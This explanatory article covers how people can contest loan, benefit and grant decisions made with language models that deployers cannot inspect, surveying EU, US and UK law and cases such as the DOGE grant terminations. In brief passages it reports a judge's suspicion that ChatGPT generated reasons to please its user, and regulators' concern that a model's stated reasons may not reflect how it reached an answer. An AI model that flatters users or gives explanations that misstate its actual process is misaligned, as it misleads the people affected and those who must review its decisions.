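# Contesting decisions made with AI models the decision-maker cannot inspect

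## Who decides, who supplies the model and what each can see

Contesting an automated decision means asking the organisation that made it, or a court or regulator with authority over it, to review the case and change the result if it was wrong. Banks, insurers and public agencies have long used formulas to help decide who gets a loan, a policy or a benefit. In the past few years, some have begun to use large language models, AI systems that take in text and produce text, often rented from the companies that trained them. The organisation that turns a person down may then be unable to inspect the model it used. Lawyers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about what a meaningful appeal requires in such cases.

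### A refused loan

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros and uploads payslips and bank statements. The bank sends the documents to a language model on another company's servers, with written instructions to judge whether the income can cover the repayments, answer "approve" or "decline", and give a reason. The model returns "decline" with the reason "unstable income", and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant holds two steady part-time jobs at once, but the model misread them as one job lost and another found to replace it.

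The applicant has the payslips and could quickly correct the mistake, but must first find out that there was one. "Unstable income" could equally refer to irregular overtime, a probation period or a month without a deposit, and the bank may not have noticed the mistake either.

### The supply chain

The model in this example is a foundation model, a large model that a company trains on an enormous and broad body of data, mostly text, and that customers can then use for many tasks. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit that text well. The weights then determine what the model produces for any given input. Whatever leads from two sets of payslips to "unstable income" is spread across the weights, so nobody can look up a line about part-time work and delete it.

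Up to four parties are involved in such a decision. The model provider trains the foundation model and sells access to it. A system vendor may build a product on the model, such as a tool for assessing loan files or insurance claims. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system and is responsible for the decision. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

The chain can be shorter, as in Nevada, where the employment department is preparing to use a Google model in unemployment appeals. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the department told reporters that it would not train its own model. It would build on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for adapting foundation models, and use retrieval-augmented generation. With this technique, the system first looks up relevant passages in a database, in this case state unemployment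 law and earlier appeals, and passes them to the model with the question. The department can read everything in such a database but cannot inspect the model that uses those passages to produce a ruling.

### What the bank holds and what it lacks

The bank has the instructions it wrote (the prompt), the documents it sent, the output, and the name of the model version. Sometimes it also has a summary of the model's reasoning, the intermediate text that many recent models generate before they answer. Some providers show customers only this summary. The bank does not have the weights, the training data or the full reasoning, and the provider may change some parts of the service without telling it. Engineers call this black-box access, which means that the user can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see what happens in between. White-box access means that the user can also examine the weights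 and the model's internal activity.

A deployer with only black-box access to a model can still disclose a good deal. The law firm ZwillGen, advising companies in *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026), lists the data used, the governing policies, the model version, the controls on the system, how the company validated it and the opportunities for human review. In the loan case, the data used might be enough to reveal the mistake. Anyone who compares the payslips with the words "unstable income" has a fair chance of spotting the two overlapping jobs. But these documents would not show why the model went wrong, or whether it goes wrong for most applicants with two jobs.

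Suppliers also have limited information about how their models are used. ZwillGen points out that a vendor can document intended uses, known limitations and test results, but usually cannot tell how much weight a customer's staff give the output or whether the customer's settings change how the system behaves. Contracts can further limit what suppliers see. Gizmodo reported that Nevada's agreement gives Google no access to personally identifiable information from the hearings. This protects claimants' privacy, but it also prevents Google, which can inspect the model, from seeing the case file.

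| | Applicant | Bank | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips and statements | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Instructions to the model | Only if the bank discloses them | Yes, unless a system vendor wrote them and keeps them secret | Depends on the contract |
| Output | Often only the reason in the refusal letter | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Full reasoning text | No | Often only a summary | Yes, for as long as it keeps it |
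| Weights and training data | No | No | Yes |
| How far staff relied on the output | No | Yes | No |

A bank can avoid part of this by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own machines. This gives the bank white-box access in the technical sense, though seldom the training data. The weights are still billions of numbers that a person cannot read as reasons for a decision.

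### How a scorecard differs

The scorecard, an older tool that lenders use, is a table of points. In an invented example, an applicant gets 40 points for more than three years with the current employer, 25 for one to three years and 10 for less than one. Other rows cover income, debts and past repayments. The bank adds up the points and lends at 200 or above. If a clerk entered the applicant's two jobs as one recent job, the applicant might score 190, with 10 points for employment. Anyone who sees the sheet can find the error that caused the refusal, replace the 10 with 40 and see that the corrected total of 220 passes.

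The same holds for some other simple models. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of questions about income, employment history, credit history and loan amount. A lender can follow each step from the application to the answer. Douglas, a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, argues that nobody can follow a large language model in this way. Methods that explain its output afterwards give an approximation, which is not guaranteed to be accurate. The output of language models is also harder to predict and reproduce, as ZwillGen notes, so the bank may get a different answer when it runs the same file again.

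Many systems mix the two. A language model reads the documents and fills in the fields, and a scorecard or a set of fixed rules then makes the decision. This is better for the applicant than a bare "decline", but only if the bank shows them the fields, because they can then see a misreading as a wrong entry in a named field.

### Four grounds of appeal

"The decision was wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

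- A fact is wrong. The applicant did not lose a job. Payslips prove this, and nobody needs to see the weights.
- The reason is bad. Suppose the model had read the payslips correctly and still returned "unstable income" because the applicant has two employers. The facts would then be right, and the dispute would be about whether two part-time jobs make an income unstable. For that the applicant needs to know the actual reason, in more detail than two words.
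- The rule is unlawful or discriminatory. If the system marks down people with several part-time jobs, and most of those people are women, the bank may be discriminating without intending to. One file can hardly show this. It takes many files, or many test applications.
- The bank should not have used the system at all, because the law forbids it for this purpose, because nobody checked that it works, or because the person with authority to decide never did so. The applicant must at least know that a model was involved.

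The effect of a successful appeal also depends on its ground. An applicant who corrects a fact gets a new decision, but the bank may still refuse, for instance because of existing debts. Defeating a bad reason has much the same effect. When a court or regulator strikes down a rule, the deployer can no longer apply it to anyone, and a finding that the deployer should not have used the system can undo every decision made with it. None of these results fixes the model, so unless the bank changes its instructions, its checks or its supplier, the same misreading may affect the next applicant with two jobs.

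### Documented uses

American scholars won a challenge of the broadest kind in May 2026. A year earlier, staff of DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that President Trump had created to cut spending, had ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes how they chose the grants. NEH staff had rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to end among those that NEH staff had marked "N/A", and pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. With each description, Fox asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to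 answer yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI for the model and testified to being unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT returned "Yes", a one-sentence summary and the hashtag "#DEI" for one project, a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, never opened the grant applications.

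The grantees could see almost none of this. The letters they received cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and, when shown some of the model's rationales, agreed that they made no sense. When the grantees sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and these contained nothing about AI. The use of ChatGPT came to light in the case only after the court ordered a fuller search and the government handed over about 3,700 more documents.

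Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported that Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. She held that they lacked authority under the agency's statute and violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. Under the ruling, the government's use of ChatGPT did not excuse its actions. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes the judge describing ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument".

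The case is encouraging for the loan applicant in one respect, because the grantees won without anyone examining ChatGPT's weights. The prompt, the descriptions and the answers were enough to show what criterion DOGE had applied, and the deployer had held all of them from the start. But getting them took a federal lawsuit, which few people would bring over 12,000 euros. The judge also wondered whether ChatGPT had produced reasons simply to satisfy what the user seemed to want. The documents could not settle that, because it depends on what happened inside the model. This made no difference to the grantees, whose main complaint was about the rule and the authority behind it, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to show that a model regularly misjudges people like them.

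Nevada uses a model in the appeal itself. A person who appeals a decision on unemployment benefits gets a hearing before a referee, who is a state employee. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the new procedure. The hearing takes place by video, and the AI system compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a recommended decision. The referee verifies the findings and legal references. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, stresses that referees keep full authority over the outcome. It also reports that the time to a decision has already fallen by up to 75%.

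In March 2026, Nevada's AI tool for drafting rulings on unemployment appeals was still weeks away from live use because it had not been accurate enough, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials were testing it on old appeals, where it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents in a case. The department's director said that both faults had been fixed. Under Google's contract, the tool must produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, which would leave the referee to catch as many as one wrong draft in ten. Officials said drafting would take five minutes and the human check another 10 to 30. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool may save no time on the simplest cases. Appeals can go through it without the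 claimant's consent.

Private companies publish less, and mostly about savings. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, had cut the income check in mortgage applications from days to seconds after moving to Google's platform. This is the step that went wrong for the applicant with two jobs. Google Cloud calls the tool an algorithm, which could be a language model or something much simpler. It also said Lloyds had put more than 18 generative AI systems into operation on the platform. Banking Exchange's *Lloyds Says GenAI Delivered £50m of Value in 2025* reports that the bank deployed over 50 generative AI tools that year. Among health insurers, PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes a shift from processing claims after treatment to deciding beforehand which treatments to approve, but it doesn't specify the kind of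 model either. The public evidence that language models are used in decisions is therefore stronger for government than for lending or insurance, where a refused customer may have no way to learn which kind of system was involved.

### Five views of what an appeal needs

There are five main views on what the loan applicant should be able to demand, and a legal system can combine several of them.

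- The bank should not automate such a decision with a model that nobody can explain; Douglas, for one, would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models.
- The model provider and any system vendor should have to give the bank the information it lacks, so that the bank can pass on a real explanation.
- The bank can explain the refusal well enough from outside, for example by working out what would have had to differ in the application for the answer to change.
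- The applicant needs a fresh decision more than an explanation, from a person who starts with the payslips and not with the model's output.
- Regulators, auditors and courts should get the access to the model that applicants and banks cannot have, and examine it on their behalf.

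## What the law promises a person who is refused

Much of what these views call for is already law somewhere, at least on paper. In the European Union, the loan applicant can ask for a human review, the data behind the refusal and an explanation. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. UK law is similar to EU law but lets banks automate more freely. Most of these rights predate the practice of renting language models and seem designed for decision-makers who know how they reached their decisions. Some of them work well enough even when the decision-maker doesn't know.

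### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's introductory recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore covers the loan case, provided nobody at the bank did more than pass on the model's "decline".

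An organisation may take such decisions only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards.

The bank can do all of this without understanding the model, because a loan officer can read the payslips, listen to the applicant and decide. Article 22 also bans, with exceptions, basing such decisions on sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. That rule is harder to follow. Bank statements often contain payments to a clinic or a union, and although the bank can instruct the model to ignore them, it cannot see whether the model did.

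Under Article 15, the right of access, a person can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to learn whether it makes automated decisions of this kind and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked. Here the law does presuppose that the bank knows the logic. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, address how much the bank must know and disclose.

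### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that uses personal data to predict whether people will repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

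That court noticed that OQ could be left without an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because it had not decided anything. The lender would owe her one but would not have the information to give it. A bank that uses a hosted model is in much the same position as that lender.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, a law firm's note on the judgment, this holds when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on how lenders behave. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a set of London barristers, quotes its observation that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The court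 also reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. A&O Shearman adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has objected. The Wiesbaden court then had to examine whether the German law on scoring provided a valid exception, which it had already seriously doubted.

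How much this helps the loan applicant depends on whether the company running the model acts for itself or for the bank. SCHUFA calculates scores on its own account and sells them, and a system vendor that did the same with a language model would probably owe the explanation itself. In the loan example, though, the model provider only runs its model on the documents and instructions that the bank sends. That probably makes it a processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on another's behalf. The bank is the controller, which determines why and how to use the data and has to answer the applicant. The duty to explain therefore stays with a bank that doesn't know the model's logic, whereas the ruling in OQ's case placed it on SCHUFA, which knew the logic behind its scores.

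The judgment is more useful against a bank that says a loan officer signs every refusal. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), a legal opinion by Wendehorst and Dorffner for the Austrian social affairs ministry, discusses this point. Lawyers had long accepted that a human without the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal does not count as human involvement. But many held that Article 22 no longer applied once someone reviewed the individual case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much. If officers confirm the model's "decline" in almost all cases, the CJEU's reasoning suggests that the model is deciding. This would extend the ruling, which concerned a score passed from one company to another. An officer who reads the payslips is also in a different position from one who just clicks "confirm".

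### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation has to contain

The second case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit standing.

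An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK more than this, or at least a proper explanation of why it could not provide more. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, thought the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to advise on what she should receive. The expert said the company should give her the personal data that had gone into the assessment, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, the expert said, so that she could check its answer.

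Most of this fits on a page for a scorecard, but only the first item and the list of other results make much sense for a language model, because nobody can work out the rest from its weights.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", and that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process is enough. The court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest decisions under Article 22. They cannot do that if they don't understand the reasons.

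For credit profiling, the court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with two jobs might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had come from continuous employment. Their income did come from continuous employment, so they would immediately see that something had gone wrong.

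A bank that uses a hosted model does not have to produce the weights, and it can look for counterfactuals by changing the application and sending it to the model again. But the CJEU also held that complexity does not release a controller from its duty to explain, and "actually applied" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. The bank can describe the procedure truthfully from its own records. For the principles, it has only the words "unstable income", which the model generated and which may or may not name what drove the answer.

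Dun & Bradstreet knew how its own scoring worked and kept the details secret, so the court did not have to consider a controller that doesn't know how its scoring works. On a strict reading of the judgment, a bank that cannot state the principles breaches Article 15 whenever it refuses to explain such a decision, and should not be using the model. On a more lenient reading, an accurate account of the procedure and a tested counterfactual are enough. The passage on counterfactuals supports the lenient reading, but it leaves the assessment to the national court. The national court also has to settle the dispute itself, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The lenient reading seems more likely to prevail for ordinary loans, although it becomes hard to defend if the same file produces different answers on different days.

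#### Trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to information if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

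This works if the company has the information. The bank cannot submit the model's weights or training data, but it could submit the results it holds for other applicants, which might show whether the model regularly rejects people with two jobs. Article 58 of the GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand the information they need from processors as well as controllers, so an authority could ask the model provider directly for the weights and training data, though the applicant has no such power.

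#### Seeing and correcting the data

This applicant may benefit more from the simpler right to check their data than from the explanation. The opening words of Article 15 guarantee that right, and the CJEU distinguished it from the right to have the logic explained. The court also confirmed that CK could use the right of access to obtain the credit profile the company had generated about her. By the same reasoning, the loan applicant should be able to see the words "unstable income" and any note the model made that one job ended and another began. If the note is wrong, Article 16 gives them the right to have the bank correct it.

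All of this is in the bank's files, so no one has to inspect the model. But the right covers only what the system has recorded. If the bank keeps only "decline" and a two-word reason, there may be no false entry about the jobs to correct, and the person may only be able to dispute the conclusion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, gives people a further right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a person can require a deployer to explain clearly what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety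 or fundamental rights.

The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems for deciding on essential public benefits. For insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a person whose insurer rejects a claim cannot rely on that entry.

Parliament added Article 86 late in the negotiations. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that its drafters deliberately made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which had been criticised for missing cases in which a human formally decides but relies on the machine. The SCHUFA ruling later removed much of the need for this extra breadth. They argue that Article 86 must still be broader than Article 22, since otherwise it would add nothing, and that in principle it covers any use that could substantially influence the outcome. The Act's recitals are somewhat narrower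 and refer to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it will probably matter mainly where a person took part in the decision.

A deployer might try to avoid the duty through an exception in Article 6(3), which takes some listed systems out of the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that a provider may use this exception when it classifies a system. But in their view, a bank that uses a high-risk system should not be able to claim afterwards that it used the system only for a minor task, since it could then avoid the duty whenever it liked.

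Article 86 requires less knowledge of the model's inner workings than the GDPR does. The bank can explain the system's role because it knows that it sent the payslips to a language model, that the model recommended refusal and that an officer confirmed the recommendation. It can also easily state the main elements of the decision if the officer weighed income, debts and the model's recommendation, but this is harder if the only element was the model's answer, "decline". The article doesn't mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law.

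#### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These sections contain the classification rules for high-risk systems, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. The regulation does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and it keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date. On its face, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

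A person who is refused may not yet be able to use Article 86. It covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed Article 6(2), the provision that makes a listed system high-risk. The applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start. The Act applies to the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts the operators from the whole Act, including Article 86 (though not from its list of prohibited practices). Every credit system that banks use today would be exempt, and Article 86 would apply to almost nothing before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does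 not change.

There is a good argument for reading the exemption more narrowly. The recitals justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities are not ready, which would make the duties in Chapter III costly to meet. But a bank needs no technical standard to tell an applicant what the model did in the procedure. Still, a cautious lawyer would not build an appeal on Article 86 alone until a court has ruled on the question. Providers also regularly replace hosted models, and if a new version counts as a significant change in design, a bank could lose the exemption through an update it did not ask for.

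The postponement also means that Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people they are using a high-risk system on them, does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act may entitle an applicant to an explanation of the model's role without requiring the bank to disclose that it used a model. The GDPR requires that disclosure only for decisions that count as fully automated.

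#### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have recast the prohibition as a list of permitted cases. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. By March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

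The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position on 25 October. The Council and Parliament must both approve any amendment, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

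US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. These rules apply whether a person, a scorecard or a language model produced the refusal.

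Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender may not just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the necessary score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. There is no exemption for trade secrets, but being allowed to withhold this explanation gives lenders much of the same protection.

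Suppose a US bank had refused the applicant with two jobs. On Regulation B's sample form, lenders can tick "temporary or irregular employment" as a reason, which seems a fair translation of "unstable income". It would also alert the applicant to a possible error, since neither job is temporary or irregular. But the bank would be vouching for a reason it had taken from the model without checking. If something else in the file had led to the model's output, the notice would be wrong and the bank could not easily tell.

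The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed such cases in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own technology is no defence. The bureau was also wary of explanations that a separate method generates after a decision. It noted that these only approximate the model and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

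Under Circular 2023-03, lenders must write in the true reason for a refusal when the sample form does not list it. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, the bureau wrote, a lender that ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" has probably broken the law, even if it considers profession relevant to future income. By this standard, "unstable income" would probably not be acceptable if the applicant was refused for having two employers.

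The bureau may not stand firmly behind these circulars today. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance more sparingly. Circulars also do not bind lenders as regulations do. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary, and applicants can sue over it themselves. A court could reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular without citing it.

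On paper, the American rule on reasons is at least as strict as the European one, and it has no exception for decisions in which a human took part. But Regulation B does not require the bank to reconsider after the applicant points out a mistake, or to have a person review the file.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California comes closer to the European approach. Its privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. (Colorado has a statute of its own, which also places duties on developers.)

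Under the rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the model's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who only confirms what the model returns would not meet this test.

California requires businesses to tell people before using automated decision-making technology and generally to let them opt out. In some cases, a business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. On request, the business must explain how the technology processed the person's information to produce the output, and how the business used that output, in enough detail for the person to understand, though it may withhold trade secrets. California's rules therefore require much the same information as Article 15 of the GDPR, but they don't send disputed trade secrets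 to an authority to weigh against the person's right to the information.

The rules name lending as a significant decision, but an ordinary bank customer in California will usually have to rely on the federal adverse action notice. The privacy act behind the rules exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and this includes most of what a consumer gives a bank when applying for a loan. The privacy act also does not cover public agencies.

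### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds. Article 22's restriction now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

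The safeguards apply to all significant automated decisions. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome. None of these safeguards depends on access to the model, but it is unsettled how much the organisation must tell the person "about" the decision.

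The UK version of Article 15 still provides for meaningful information about the logic. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* and *SCHUFA* judgments into account, but unlike courts in the EU, they do not have to follow them.

The most detailed official advice is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office, then the data protection regulator, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It describes several kinds of explanation, including the reasons for the outcome, the data used, who is responsible, and what the organisation did to make the system fair and safe. Only the first, the reasons for the outcome, depends heavily on how the model works, so a bank with black-box access could provide most of the others from its own records. An organisation that buys a system remains responsible for being able to explain the system's decisions. The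 guidance predates the new Act and the spread of language models, and the regulator has promised to revise its advice on automated decisions.

### The rights side by side

| Right | Who owes it | What triggers it | Trade secrets | Can the bank fulfil it without seeing inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention and contest (GDPR, Article 22) | The controller, which can be a scoring company | A fully automated decision with significant effects, based on contract or consent | Not an issue, as the right is to a review | Yes |
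| Explanation of the logic (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The controller | A request about such a decision | An authority or court balances the interests | The procedure yes, the principles only in part |
| Copy and correction of data (GDPR, Articles 15 and 16) | The controller | A request; for correction, an inaccuracy | The same balancing for access | Yes, if the system recorded the data |
| Explanation of the AI system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | The deployer | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system; practical effect before December 2027 uncertain | No rule of its own; other laws may allow exceptions | Mostly |
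| Specific reasons (US Regulation B) | The creditor | A refusal of credit, automated or not | No exemption, but no duty to explain how a factor counted | Only if it can establish the actual reason |
| Opt-out or human appeal, and access to the logic (California) | Businesses under the state's privacy act | A significant decision without real human involvement; most bank loan data exempt | The business may withhold them | The appeal yes, the logic only in part |
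| Information, representations, human intervention and contest (UK, Article 22C) | The controller | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No specific rule | Mostly |

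## The view that a decision which cannot be explained should not be automated

The bank in the loan example cannot tell the applicant why the model treated two steady jobs as one job lost and another found. But the bank chose that model when it could have kept its scorecard, and it saves money whenever a loan officer does not have to read a file. The applicant had no say in this. People who would keep opaque models out of such decisions can therefore argue that the bank should bear the consequences of the opacity, and that it must not let the model refuse anyone if it cannot explain the refusal.

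If the law let lenders automate decisions they cannot explain, they would have a good reason to prefer tools they do not understand. A bank using a scorecard would have to admit to a customer who objects that it gives only 10 points for a recent job, and defend that choice. A competitor using a language model could avoid this by saying that it cannot see inside the model. Under a ban, a company that wanted to sell models to banks would have to build ones that banks can explain.

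Proponents of this view can also object to relying on appeals to catch mistakes, because a person can hardly contest a reason they never learn. In a Finnish case, a lender automatically refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and discovered that he would have got the money if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Many people would not ask. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know that they can ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A rule against automating decisions that cannot be explained also protects people who do not ask, because it applies before the bank starts using the system.

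### The Dutch draft guidance

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a trade press report, includes both the Finnish case and the survey. It covers the Dutch data protection authority, the regulator that has come closest to this view. In April 2026 the authority published 31 pages of draft guidance on how organisations must explain fully automated decisions, which places models on a scale from insightful to opaque.

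Small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple formulas are at the insightful end. The authority's example is a formula that predicts the price of a house in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre, so anyone with a calculator can check that a house of 70 square metres comes to 450,000.

Models with many rules or variables, and some neural networks, fall in the middle. An organisation can make them partly transparent with additional techniques, such as estimating how much each piece of data contributed to the result or producing counterfactual explanations. But the authority cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check the decision, and it warns organisations that they may have to add information of their own.

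Opaque models have many inputs, and changing one may have a large effect, a small effect or the opposite of the expected effect. The authority writes that no techniques yet seem to explain these models' decisions sufficiently. An organisation must therefore determine before deployment whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain.

The authority also rejects the obvious shortcut of asking a language model for its reasons. Someone who asks a model for the square root of 9 gets the answer 3, and on asking why, learns that 3 times 3 is 9. That is true, but it is a fact about the number and not about how the model arrived at it. In the same way, "the applicant changed jobs in March" might justify "unstable income" without having had any part in producing it. (Experiments on how often such accounts are accurate come later.)

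According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, a personal explanation has to tell the person which of their data counted, how heavily each factor weighed in their own case, what intermediate steps the algorithm took and how the data relate to the outcome. Citing an Amsterdam court, the Dutch data protection authority also tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly". To follow that advice, the bank would have to claim more than it knows. After sending altered versions of the file to the model, it could honestly write only that the second employer may have counted against the applicant.

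The provider's secrecy would not excuse the bank from explaining the decision. According to the draft, a real trade secret can justify shortening an explanation but never omitting it, and the organisation must tell the person that it has left something out and why.

None of this bans language models by name, but Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque systems for such decisions are unlikely to meet their obligations. That conclusion is uncertain because the guidance is a draft. The authority planned to finalise it later in 2026, according to CPDP's conference workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The guidance also seems stricter than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the CJEU said a counterfactual could be enough for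 credit profiling, and the court's ruling would prevail if the two conflict.

### Houston's teachers

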